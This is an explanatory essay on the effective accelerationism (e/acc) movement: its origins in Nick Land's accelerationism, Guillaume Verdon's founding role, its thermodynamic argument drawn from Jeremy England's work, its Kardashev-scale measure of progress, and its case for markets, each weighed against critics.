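# Effective accelerationism (e/acc): its doctrine, its online culture and its critics

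## What effective accelerationism is and where it came from

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a loosely organised movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members hold that technology, and artificial intelligence above all, should advance as fast as it can, without regulators or worried experts slowing it. They expect faster progress to solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change, and in time to spread intelligence into space, possibly in machines rather than people. The best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and his co-founders justify the programme by arguing from physics that nature already favours growth, and by describing markets as a form of intelligence that no planner can match.

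E/acc has always been clearer about whom it opposes than about what it proposes. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names two chief adversaries, AI safety, the research field concerned with the harm advanced AI might do, and effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good. E/acc's followers call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want to slow technology down "decels", short for decelerationists. The second label also covers the degrowth movement, which seeks a planned reduction of production and consumption in rich countries.

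### The word and its earlier owners

The word "accelerationism" appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*, but it entered philosophy through the theorist Benjamin Noys. In *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), he used it for a strand of 1970s French thought that he wanted to argue against. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had asked in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further with it, and they leaned towards going further. On their account, capitalism keeps dissolving fixed customs and ties, then puts up new boundaries by turning everything into goods for sale. They suggested that the dissolving had perhaps not gone far enough, in which case a radical should speed it up.

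Nick Land kept the idea that capitalism dissolves social structures but dropped the hope that this would lead to revolution. In the 1990s he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective of staff and students at the University of Warwick who mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, cybernetics and jungle music. They described capitalism as continually overturning itself and ending in a technological singularity, at which artificial intelligence surpasses and eliminates humanity. The unit had disbanded by the early 2000s. Land later moved to China and became involved in the Dark Enlightenment, a movement whose adherents reject equality and democracy and want chief executives to run states.

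An anthology of Land's writings brought the ideas back into circulation in 2011, and a left-wing version soon followed. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that capitalism had stagnated and that the left should take over the technology and infrastructure capitalism had built, including the automation of work, to move beyond it. By the mid-2010s, "accelerationism" covered both people who wanted to move beyond capitalism and people who wanted to intensify it. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) finds that the left-wing movement has largely died out and that the surviving versions are right-wing.

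### What e/acc keeps from Land, and what it changes

The main idea e/acc inherited from Land is that capitalism is itself a kind of mind. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's founding statement, argues that individuals form larger bodies such as companies and states, which it calls "meta-organisms", and that these bodies compete for resources. In this account, competition tends to move resources towards the bodies that are useful to civilisation as a whole, so the whole system finds opportunities and adapts to them, as an intelligence does. A footnote credits Land with the same view of capitalism. The statement also refers to a "technocapital singularity". Technocapital, another of Land's ideas, is technology and capital taken together as one self-reinforcing process.

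Supporters of e/acc differ in how openly they acknowledge Land's influence. Ali Breland's *Merchants of Death* traces the movement's origins to Land and reports that its current proponents distance themselves from him. But Verdon called himself "Landian" in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, explaining that he takes capitalism to be literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm. He adopts a thesis about markets there, not Land's later case against democracy.

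E/acc draws a different moral from Land's. In his account, the process continues regardless of what people approve of or hope for. Jezos and his co-author see the same process as good and write of having "faith" in it. They think people ought to help it along because it leads to larger and smarter civilisations. Their aim does differ from Land's, but less than their cheerful tone suggests. They also declare no particular allegiance to biological life, so the future they welcome need not contain many humans.

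Older accelerationists found e/acc tame. *Effective Accelerationism* (XG, 2023), by a blogger from the earlier scene, calls it "a centrist accelerationism" and reports with some amusement that Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, more or less agreed. Tan had objected to a hostile description of accelerationism by saying that he was a moderate Democrat, that e/acc was nonpartisan and that its core was technological optimism. In an informal Twitter poll cited by The New Atlantis, e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right. Noys nevertheless classifies e/acc as right accelerationism, since it wants deregulated technology and trusts the capitalist market to deliver it. Tan and the poll describe how supporters vote or see themselves, while Noys is classifying the theory. He has the better case about the theory, because nothing in the founding texts looks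 for a way out of capitalism.

The violent far right uses "accelerationism" differently, to mean hastening the collapse of society through racial terror so that a white ethnic state can replace it. Noys compares this method to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, when far-right attackers tried to destabilise the existing order and so bring on an authoritarian one. He sees right accelerationism persisting in both e/acc and today's violent far right, and notes that both spread their message through manifestos and memes. But far-right accelerationists want to break the social order, whereas e/acc supporters want the economy to grow faster and want to avoid collapse.

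### The ideas that e/acc answers

E/acc's founders took the other half of the name, "effective", as a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, for instance by comparing charities by how much each improves people's lives per dollar. One part of EA gives great weight to future generations and, partly for that reason, treats AI as a threat to human survival. E/acc's founders also reject charity as a method. Mother Jones reported a Twitter post in which Jezos wrote that giving to charity is a waste because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and that the money should go into startups. The two movements have a more basic disagreement about what to measure. Many effective altruists measure wellbeing and suffering, but Verdon told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics and that the energy a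 civilisation captures is a better measure of its progress.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Societies usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by having accidents and correcting them, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to correct it. This is the argument for caution before anyone has seen the harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, began to concentrate on such risks from AI in 2005. In May 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a public statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". E/acc's supporters generally think the risk is negligible. They add that people learn about a technology only by building it, and that halting civilisation's progress would itself be a catastrophe.

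Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend and value. Those who fear AI catastrophe mostly fear a very capable misaligned system, one that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and that they can no longer correct. The founders of e/acc have denied that it opposes alignment research, although critics often think it does. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord, Jezos's pseudonymous co-author, calling "reliability engineering" valuable work while also hoping that the "apocalyptoids" will lose. Many in the movement expect alignment to come largely from competition between numerous AI systems. In 2026 Verdon said he was also interested in how to align human culture with the persistence of machines, which few safety researchers would recognise as alignment.

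### The founding

Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, calling it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and inviting readers to join. The reception was mixed. Several users asked what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword". The movement's earliest known text is a newsletter post that set out the idea that same month, published under four pseudonyms: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle.

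The group formed in Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. The Free Press reported in December 2023 that the first of these conversations drew fewer than ten people and involved mostly Jezos and bayeslord.

On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which they described as a physics-first view of the movement's principles. It is a list of short points, which they said were "quickly put together", and it moves from the origin of life through markets to machine intelligence. It closes with answers to "AGI alarmists" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most of what human minds can). The Free Press gives the four-line summary that went with it: readers should stop fighting the universe's thermodynamic will, they cannot stop the acceleration, they might as well embrace it, and, as the last line,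 the word "accelerate".

Verdon told Hsu and a colleague in 2026 that he started during the isolation of the Covid pandemic, when he was working on secret projects at X, Google's research laboratory, and felt watched. He said an anonymous account let him think in public, and he chose a name that would lead anyone curious about his identity towards Amazon. He also wanted strangers to judge his ideas without knowing his position. By his account, long conversations in Twitter Spaces led to the first post. He then wrote the July statement with bayeslord during what he expected to be his last two weeks of holiday before founding his company, Extropic.

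He also gives a larger motive. He says the San Francisco Bay Area had one ideology, effective altruism and AI doom, and needed a counterweight. Because Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, he deliberately took the position opposite to the prevailing one and played a character louder than himself.

Reporting from the time supports much of this. The July 2022 text already contrasts e/acc with "anti-AGI factions of EA", so Verdon did not add the quarrel in hindsight. The New Atlantis described the founders as complaining of a "monoculture", and the investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, introduced e/acc as a counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements.

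Other parts of Verdon's account fit less well. He says every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab" when he came to the Bay Area "three and some change years ago". Counted back from mid-2026, that puts his arrival after the May 2022 post, so he can hardly have founded the movement in response to what he found there. Fear of AI also did not dominate Silicon Valley in early 2022. The New Atlantis describes AI safety before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a niche that the industry supported out of goodwill without engaging with it seriously. The monoculture he remembers looks more like 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed public warnings. Jezos also admitted at the time that his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. He may well have worked out the memetic strategy he now describes along the way.

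Calling him the sole founder is also too simple. The podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, introduces Jezos as "the creator" of e/acc. Emily Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, wrote more cautiously that he "claims to have founded" the movement. The May post had four signatures, and Verdon himself mentions the others. The July statement refers readers to "the original post by Swarthy", the name of the newsletter that carried it.

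### From 2022 to 2026

- **May 2022:** Jezos announces e/acc, and the four-author post appears.
- **10 July 2022:** Jezos and bayeslord publish their *Notes*.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calls for a pause of at least six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
- **October 2023:** The investor Marc Andreessen publishes his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which several newspapers read as a statement of e/acc.
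- **November 2023:** Hundreds of AI enthusiasts fill a San Francisco nightclub for a party under an "Accelerate" banner, as Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, reports. Later that month OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within a week; Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* records the popular reading of the affair as effective altruists against accelerationists.
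- **December 2023:** Forbes identifies Jezos as Verdon. By now, The Free Press reports, the Twitter Spaces draw up to 10,000 listeners.
- **November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the American presidential election, and some technology executives and investors welcome the result in e/acc's terms.
- **December 2024:** Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) presents him as an advocate of decentralised AI and asks whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI".
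- **August 2025:** Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, discuss the movement's roots in thermodynamics.
- **April 2026:** Andreessen's firm posts a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.
- **Mid-2026:** Verdon tells Hsu that his side has won the argument over regulating AI, "at least for now". *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum long associated with AI safety, pronounces the movement mostly dead and hardly mentioned on Twitter any more.

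### The doctrine's main claims

Nobody has fixed an official creed. The claims that Verdon, bayeslord and their allies return to run from physics to politics:

1. Nature favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy (energy that can do useful work) and use it up. Life, intelligence and civilisation are such arrangements, and people should help them grow.
2. Markets are a form of intelligence. Many different firms and ideas in competition adapt better than any central authority can.
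3. Faster progress makes civilisation safer, because a society that stands still will sooner or later meet a shock it cannot survive.
4. The great danger in AI is a singleton, a single system or controlling body with no rival able to check it. The remedy is to spread AI among many hands.
5. Intelligence matters whatever it runs on, and need not remain human.
6. Growth has no natural stopping point on Earth, since most of the universe's free energy lies beyond it.
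7. Beliefs about the future help to bring that future about, so spreading optimism is useful work and spreading fear is dangerous.
8. Building and funding technology companies does more good than charity.
9. Governments should hold off regulating AI, at least until people understand how the technology works.

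## The argument from thermodynamics

Physics carries most of the weight in e/acc's founding statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, and Verdon still argues from it. When he debated Buterin in 2026, the two men took up thermodynamics straight after the opening, according to the running order of a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Laid out as premises, the argument goes like this:

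1. When energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and so preserves and copies its own arrangement. This is the founders' version of dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.
3. Life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all instances of this process.
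4. Larger and smarter civilisations capture more free energy, so the universe leans towards them.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The first four steps describe the world, and the fifth is advice about what to do. England argued for a more careful version of step 1. The founders added the claim that physics favours some whole futures over others, and the advice to follow that tendency. Their tone also differs from his. Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016), a profile of England, reports that he avoids the word "consciousness" as too loaded. Jezos and bayeslord posit that consciousness is "a simple phase transition" that more scale and more evolution will bring about.

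### Free energy and entropy

Energy is never destroyed, but free energy, the part that can do work, gets used up. A hot cup of tea in a cold kitchen could in principle run a tiny engine off the difference in temperature. An hour later all the energy is still there, but it has spread evenly through the room and can no longer run an engine. For a system at a steady temperature, physicists write free energy as F = E − TS, the total energy minus the product of temperature and entropy.

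Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles would look the same at large scale. Heat spread through a room can be arranged in vastly more ways than the same heat concentrated in a cup, so the spread-out state has higher entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, apart from fluctuations that matter only at very small scales. A process "dissipates" free energy when it uses that energy up and leaves heat behind.

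Life is consistent with the second law. A plant takes in concentrated energy as sunlight, builds orderly tissue with some of it and gives off the rest as diffuse heat, so total entropy rises while the plant grows. Jezos and bayeslord are right that living things survive by finding free energy and using it up, but their argument depends on a stronger claim, that nature tends towards whatever uses up more of it.

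### What it costs to make a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, asked how much heat a thing must give off when it copies itself. The basic laws of motion work equally well backwards. A film of a bacterium dividing, run in reverse, therefore shows something those laws permit: one of two cells comes apart into the food that built it. Nobody has ever seen this happen. England connected that lopsidedness to heat, and Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, writes the general relation behind the result as a ratio:

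Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [ p(forward) / p(reverse) ]

Here Q is the average heat released into the surroundings, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which makes Q/kT a pure number. ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, in the same units. p(forward) is the probability that the system goes from its starting condition (one bacterium and some food) to its final one (two bacteria) in a given time, and p(reverse) is the probability that it goes back. So the heat released divided by kT, plus the internal entropy change, is at least the logarithm of the forward probability divided by the reverse probability.

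The left side is the total entropy that the change produces, so the inequality sets the minimum entropy needed for a given degree of irreversibility. A change that is a million times likelier to happen than to undo itself must produce at least ln(1,000,000), or about 14, units of entropy. But a change that produces 14 units is not necessarily a million times likelier than its reversal. It may be only twice as likely, in which case the rest of the entropy does not make reversal any less likely.

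The inequality also does not compare one future with another. Suppose a system can move from state A to either B or C, and the move to B gives off far more heat. England's result relates each move to its reverse, but it does not determine whether B or C will happen. A tank of petrol would give off a great deal of heat if it burned, but it can sit for years without burning because nothing has pushed it over the energy barrier to combustion.

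The founders' word "exponentially" has a basis in the work of the physicists Chris Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, which they cite. In 1999 Crooks showed that a single microscopic path is more likely than the same path run backwards by a factor that grows exponentially with the heat released. That relation is exact, but it too compares a path with its own reversal. When physicists group an enormous number of paths together as "a cell divides", the equality becomes the inequality above. Kolchinsky notes that irreversibility at that coarser level often understates the true dissipation by many orders of magnitude.

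*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), the preprint of the same paper, estimates the minimum heat that an *E. coli* bacterium must give off if it divides every 20 minutes. The calculation requires the probability that a new cell turns back into food, which nobody can measure. England instead used the probability that all of the cell's roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, break by themselves, reasoning that true reversal must be even less likely. On that estimate, a real bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat. England found this remarkably efficient, since a cell that gave off even half as much would be close to the physical limit. He was impressed by how little heat the bacterium gives off, which is nearly the opposite of Jezos and bayeslord's claim that consuming free energy and producing entropy faster is "more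 optimal".

His comparison of RNA and DNA makes the same kind of point. An RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that joins it supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, perhaps 30 million years by England's figure, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16. This is more than the reaction supplies, so the bound rules that process out. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* links the result to an older suggestion that RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

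Physicists have taken the underlying work seriously. *Biology and nonequilibrium*, a 2015 commentary on England's paper, rederives his relation by a different route and calls the physical principles credible. It also gives a fair reading of the biological consequence, that a replicator which dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster". The word "potential" is accurate because dissipation permits durable things to grow fast but does not cause them to.

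Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality but denies that it limits the growth and death rates biologists measure. The reverse of copying is a cell turning back into the exact ingredients that made it. Real cells die in other ways and leave waste behind, and no law connects the speed of that process with the entropy that copying produces. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. At that rate, England's formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, while his estimate for a real division is about 330 billion, so the minimum is too low to be useful to a biologist. Kolchinsky also shows that England's substitution of ordinary breakdown for reversed copying can fail outright for RNA. In the presence of enough pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, the copying reaction has run backwards at up to a link a minute, while ordinary breakdown takes years.

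E/acc can still make the modest claim that growth requires free energy, and that a civilisation needs plenty of it to build many lasting things. Few of e/acc's opponents would dispute this.

### From a cost to a tendency

In 2015 England addressed the question e/acc's argument depends on, which is where a driven system will end up when many outcomes are possible. In his account, randomly jostling particles sometimes face an energy barrier too high to cross by jostling alone. An outside source of energy, such as light, shaking or a voltage, can push them over it. If they then lose that energy as heat, they can't use it to get back. Changes made while the system was absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy are therefore harder to reverse, so they accumulate. Over time, the arrangement looks as though someone had designed it to suit its energy source.

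The formula behind this compares two outcomes on three factors: how much energy each outcome contains, how easily the system can reach it, and how reliably the system absorbs work along the way. To isolate the last factor, England compares outcomes of equal energy and supposes that a great many of them are equally easy to reach. Among those, the most likely have a history of reliably high absorption, and their advantage is exponential. He called the supposition a speculative hypothesis that experimenters had to test system by system. Jezos and bayeslord stated the exponential advantage without the supposition it depends on.

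England could point to some encouraging experiments. When researchers put 40 conducting beads in oil under a high voltage, the beads tended to gather into branching structures that dissipated energy faster than their random starting arrangement. Silver nanoparticles that assembled under laser light formed clumps whose response to light shifted towards the laser's wavelength. England offered the nanoparticle result only as tentative support.

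A year earlier, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) had made the case more boldly in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. They claimed to have a general theoretical argument that driven systems tend towards organised states that reliably absorb and dissipate energy, and stressed that it requires neither self-replication nor natural selection. This is the closest England's work comes to the founders' view that evolution is a special case of a wider physical principle. Even here, systems adapt to a particular energy source in a particular environment. Beads under a voltage adapt to that voltage, and nothing in the argument implies that they would seek another source of energy.

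England also made clear that a system that has absorbed energy in the past will not necessarily keep absorbing it. If a glass goblet is shaken at the right frequency, the most likely result may be broken shards, which no longer resonate. He wrote that dissipation need not rise over time, and that close to equilibrium a system settles where its entropy production is as low as the conditions allow. This is hard to reconcile with a law of ever-increasing energy capture.

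Later research has not turned the hypothesis into such a law. The title of *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) refers to avoiding energy as well as seeking it. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) starts from the premise that tiny self-propelled particles still tend to form random structures, unadapted to their environment, unless someone controls how they dissipate energy. It proposes a way to add the missing bias. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) studies the idea in a simplified quantum model. Research on the hypothesis continues, but it concerns small systems and is some distance from a forecast for civilisations.

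A better version of step 2 is that intelligent beings can reach free energy that blind processes leave alone. Verdon came near it when he told Hsu that much of the universe's reward lies behind a barrier of difficulty that intelligence can climb or punch through. This version is surely true. Oil, for example, lay in the ground for millions of years until people learned to drill for it. But it only describes what intelligence makes possible once it exists. How often intelligence arises, how long it lasts and what it does with the energy are questions for biology and history. The thermodynamics is much the same whatever the answers, and a process such as a wildfire can dissipate energy very quickly without building anything.

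### Energy as a measure of progress

If capturing energy is the goal, e/acc needs a way to keep score, and it uses the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the original in 1964 to sort possible alien civilisations by the power at their command. Its continuous version is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, so K = (13.3 − 6)/10 = 0.73. Every tenth of a point is a tenfold increase in power, and reaching K = 1 would take 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times what people use now.

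Hsu illustrated the number for Verdon by imagining aliens who visit and find a few cities and a handful of probes, then return much later to find the inhabitants capturing half the energy of their sun. The sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the formula gives the later civilisation a score of 2.03. Hsu added that maximising this is quite a different goal from maximising the happiness of apes, and asked whether it was a fair account of e/acc's goal. Verdon replied, "Yeah, totally."

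He also bases career advice on the scale, saying that people should choose whichever action open to them would raise civilisation's score fastest. He calls this following the "Kardashev gradient", and says he did it when he left an established position in quantum computing to build more energy-efficient hardware for AI.

That choice shows that the formula leaves out what a civilisation gets for its energy. Verdon describes the scale as measuring free energy captured and put towards the sustenance and growth of civilisation, but P counts every watt equally. If two towns keep their houses equally warm, the one with worse insulation scores higher because it uses more energy. More efficient AI chips raise K only if customers spend the savings on more computing, which they may well do. Verdon plainly cares about efficiency, as he also marvels that a human brain runs on 20 watts.

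### Persistence in place of pleasure

By 2026 Verdon had based the theory on persistence instead of energy. He told Hsu that he wants to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation, roughly how long it holds together. On this account, anything that lasts must predict its surroundings well enough to avoid fatal surprises. As the surroundings become more complicated, it has to become smarter, and staying smart takes energy. The energy a system captures is therefore a sign of how well it keeps itself going.

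The theory treats pleasure and pain as signals. Pain indicates that an animal may be about to die. In Verdon's example, the pain of a break-up tracks a lower chance of passing on one's genes or ideas. He calls such feelings a "biased and noisy estimator" of expected persistence and asks why anyone would maximise the estimator instead of what it estimates. He is arguing against hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that brings the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. He attributes this view to effective altruism, though he admits that he does not know whether all effective altruists hold it. He argues that maximising pleasure leads to slot machines, TikTok and people on drugs in virtual-reality headsets.

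Many moral philosophers share the worry about the headsets without concluding that survival is what matters. The argument about signals also proves less than Verdon wants. Pain may well have evolved because it helped animals survive, but it does not follow that pain matters only as a clue about survival. When a patient has life-saving surgery without anaesthetic, the pain is a false alarm. Most people think this pain is bad whatever its effects, but a theory that values only persistence can object to it only if it slows recovery or deters people from having operations.

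For scientific support, Verdon appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose "free energy principle" describes living things as systems that keep surprise low. Verdon says he has teamed up with people from Friston's school and that papers are coming. In Friston's theory, free energy is a statistical quantity that organisms minimise, which essentially means they avoid inputs that conflict with what they expect, according to The MIT Press Podcast's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* (2026). E/acc uses the term in its thermodynamic sense, and wants civilisation to capture as much free energy as it can. Verdon does not equate the two. He says that persisting in Friston's sense is "correlated" with capturing more energy and burning it. That is often true, but bacterial spores survive for years by shutting almost everything down. The philosopher Kathryn Nave also disputes the principle as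 biology, arguing in her 2025 book that it cannot adequately explain living organisms, according to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*.

A harder problem, which Verdon recognises, is deciding what should persist. A lineage has to change to keep up with its environment, but if it changes fast, it loses its connection with what it started as. If a civilisation of machines remembered nothing of us, it is unclear whether we would have persisted or been replaced. Verdon would judge from the standpoint of lifelike matter in general, whether or not its minds are biological. Someone else might judge from the standpoint of humanity, or of a single country. Physics cannot settle which standpoint to use, and England's work supports this objection. In the 2012 preprint, he points out that the "self" in self-replication appears nowhere in a description of the atoms. It arises only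 when an observer decides which patterns count, as when a microbiologist looks at each arrangement of the particles and reports how many healthy bacteria it contains. Persistence also depends on someone deciding what counts as the same thing, so it cannot be the observer-free measure that Verdon hoped to put in place of pleasure.

### From what happens to what people should do

Even if all four steps of the physics are correct, the fifth may not follow from them. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers on morals tend to move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. A reader commenting on the founding notes makes the same objection with a story. Your mother has cancer, and her doctor could treat it but declines because, he says, it is the "will of the universe" that she die and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus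 in her body go to younger living things. He spends the rest of the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralisation. His scientific statements may all be correct, but they give him no reason to let her die.

Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, people should perhaps demolish all tall buildings because gravity pulls things down. A defender answered that e/acc favors expanding life, which captures free energy to preserve itself, rather than accepting whatever nature does. On this view, a virus that wipes out humanity is bad even though it spreads well. The reply is sensible, but it gives up the attempt to derive a value from thermodynamics, because "life is worth expanding" is itself a value. Thermodynamics can help people who already hold that value work out how to act on it.

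Jezos and bayeslord are inconsistent on this point in their notes. They state as a physical principle that matter converts free energy to entropy, but when they explain the "will of the universe", they write that civilisations convert free energy to *utility*. Physicists can calculate entropy, but only utility, which here means whatever somebody finds useful, is something anyone would want more of.

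Verdon's persistence version works better in the case of the cancer patient, since a tumour that kills its host also ends its own line. But it justifies treating her only to the extent that her survival helps civilisation persist. If she is old and retired, that leaves little reason to treat her, and ordinary doctors don't reason that way.

Verdon's strongest defence would be to stop claiming that he derives his ethics from physics. Every moral theory starts from something it does not prove. Brain scans can show a utilitarian where pleasure happens but not that pleasure is good, and Verdon could likewise take the value of persistence as his starting point. That would be respectable, though e/acc would then have no extra authority from physics and would have to be judged, like its rivals, by what it recommends in cases like these. Verdon wants more than that, and compares his critics to people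 shouting at Galileo for taking the Earth out of the centre. But Galileo could show people the moons of Jupiter, and it is hard to say what observation would show that persistence is the measure of good.

### If it is inevitable, why campaign for it?

Verdon told Hsu that progress of this kind is inevitable, that "anything that can happen will happen", and that nobody has the power to stop it. Yet he has spent four years urging people not to stop it. A good outcome is not guaranteed if, as he imagines in the same interview, the doomers could win, progress could stall and an asteroid could wipe out a civilisation too backward to deflect it.

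Even if acceleration is inevitable, that does not by itself make campaigning for it pointless. Ancient critics of fate argued that if everything is fated, a sick man need not call the doctor, since he will either recover or not. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that the man may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. In the same way, e/acc's campaigning could be one of the causes of acceleration. The founders also speak of helping the process go faster, and it can make sense to hasten something that would happen eventually. Verdon further replies that people can at least avoid self-defeating mistakes or causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there". This answer is humane but strange, because he denies that suffering is an objective quantity.

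His more considered response is "Accelerate or die", which he explains as a claim about selection. In his account, everything competes for a place in the future, including genes, ideas and companies, and whatever adapts quickly spreads while whatever stands still fades out. He backs this with Ronald Fisher's theorem on natural selection, which is part of e/acc's theory of markets. Hsu imagined half the world slowing AI down while the other half developed it without restraint, and expected the slow half to become irrelevant. On this reading, the outcome is inevitable for the population as a whole but each member still has a choice, so there is no contradiction in urging people to choose well.

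The argument commits e/acc to a factual claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Verdon says accelerationists are likelier to pass on both their ideas and their genes, while a doomer in a bunker passes on neither. Military and economic history gives him some support, since societies with better technology have often overrun their neighbours. The claim about genes is harder to support. Hsu joked that anyone who objects can join the Amish, but the Amish have large families and are growing fast while avoiding much modern technology.

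Winning also does not make the winner good. Verdon complains at length about "parasites", power-seekers who exploit other people's decency to enrich themselves. By his own description, they have existed in every society and are prospering. If persistence were the measure of good, he should have some respect for them. He can answer that they weaken the civilisation they live off, but he would then be choosing to value the civilisation's persistence over theirs, and that choice does not follow from selection.

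The selection argument also depends on competition staying open. Hsu said a slowdown would need something like a world government, because a single country left outside could race ahead. Verdon replied that there will always be a rebellious group somewhere. If he is right, a global halt to AI cannot last, and he has much less to fear from one. Yet he fears it a great deal, and told Hsu he would rather die than see a central authority with a monopoly on AI succeed.

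## Markets, variance and the case against central control

Jezos and bayeslord describe capitalism as a search that many firms carry out at once. They argue that the search is fast because the firms differ, and conclude that central control will slow it down. This defence of markets does not depend on e/acc's physics, because someone who rejects the "will of the universe" can still think that competing firms find better technologies than officials do.

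### Capitalism as a form of intelligence

The founders call bodies such as companies and states "meta-organisms". Competition among them works like the bakery trade in a small town. A bakery that makes good bread earns money and expands, while one that makes bad bread closes and its ovens and bakers go elsewhere, so nobody has to decide how many bakeries the town needs. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* calls this sorting, across a whole economy, a form of intelligence. It resembles a learning program that tries things and shifts its effort towards whatever scores well. Verdon told Hsu that markets also turn greed into "emergent altruism", since even a selfish baker has to make bread that other people want.

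Verdon pictures the search as "many walkers in the landscape of ideas". Computer scientists call the choice each walker faces exploration versus exploitation. A diner exploits when she returns to the best restaurant she knows, and explores when she tries an unknown one, which will usually be worse but occasionally becomes her new favourite. Verdon thinks a central authority would only exploit, because however clever it is, it can sample only so much of the world. He offers his own company, Extropic, as an example of exploration. It is trying to reinvent the computer chip, and he says some people have to make such attempts whether or not they work.

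However, a learning program gets better at whatever its score measures, and markets score firms by profit. Profit tracks usefulness fairly well for bread, but badly for cigarettes or for medicines needed by people with no money. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that "maximize profit" will not automatically lead to the technology people want, so they have to choose its direction deliberately. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI developed in an economy at odds with human wellbeing is unlikely to serve wellbeing either. It finds e/acc's "blind faith in markets" more worrying than its faith in technology. "Blind" is unfair to the founders, who do give reasons for trusting markets. But Verdon believes capitalism is literally an AI algorithm, which gives him reason to ask whether it is aligned.

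### What a regulator cannot know

The founders mainly object that regulators know too little. Officials see only part of the economy, and reports lose detail on their way up a hierarchy. Officials then act on what the *Notes* call "low-order" models. For example, a first-order model of a rent cap predicts lower rents, while a second-order model also includes the possibility that landlords will build fewer flats. The founders think these reactions continue well beyond what anyone can follow, because society is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow into large ones. They argue that even a government that watched everybody would fail if it had to reduce what it saw to models that humans can read.

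Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against central control in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He pointed out that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are about to become available. Prices let people act on what strangers know. If a tin mine closes, tin rises in price and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know about the mine.

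Hayek shared e/acc's distrust of planners, but he denied that a market order has any purpose of its own and thought it served the separate purposes of the people in it. E/acc's founders give civilisation a goal, growth, and rank outcomes by it. Hayek's tin example also counts against their complaint about simple models. A price is about as simple as a model can be, one number that leaves out nearly everything about the mine, and Hayek admired it for that reason.

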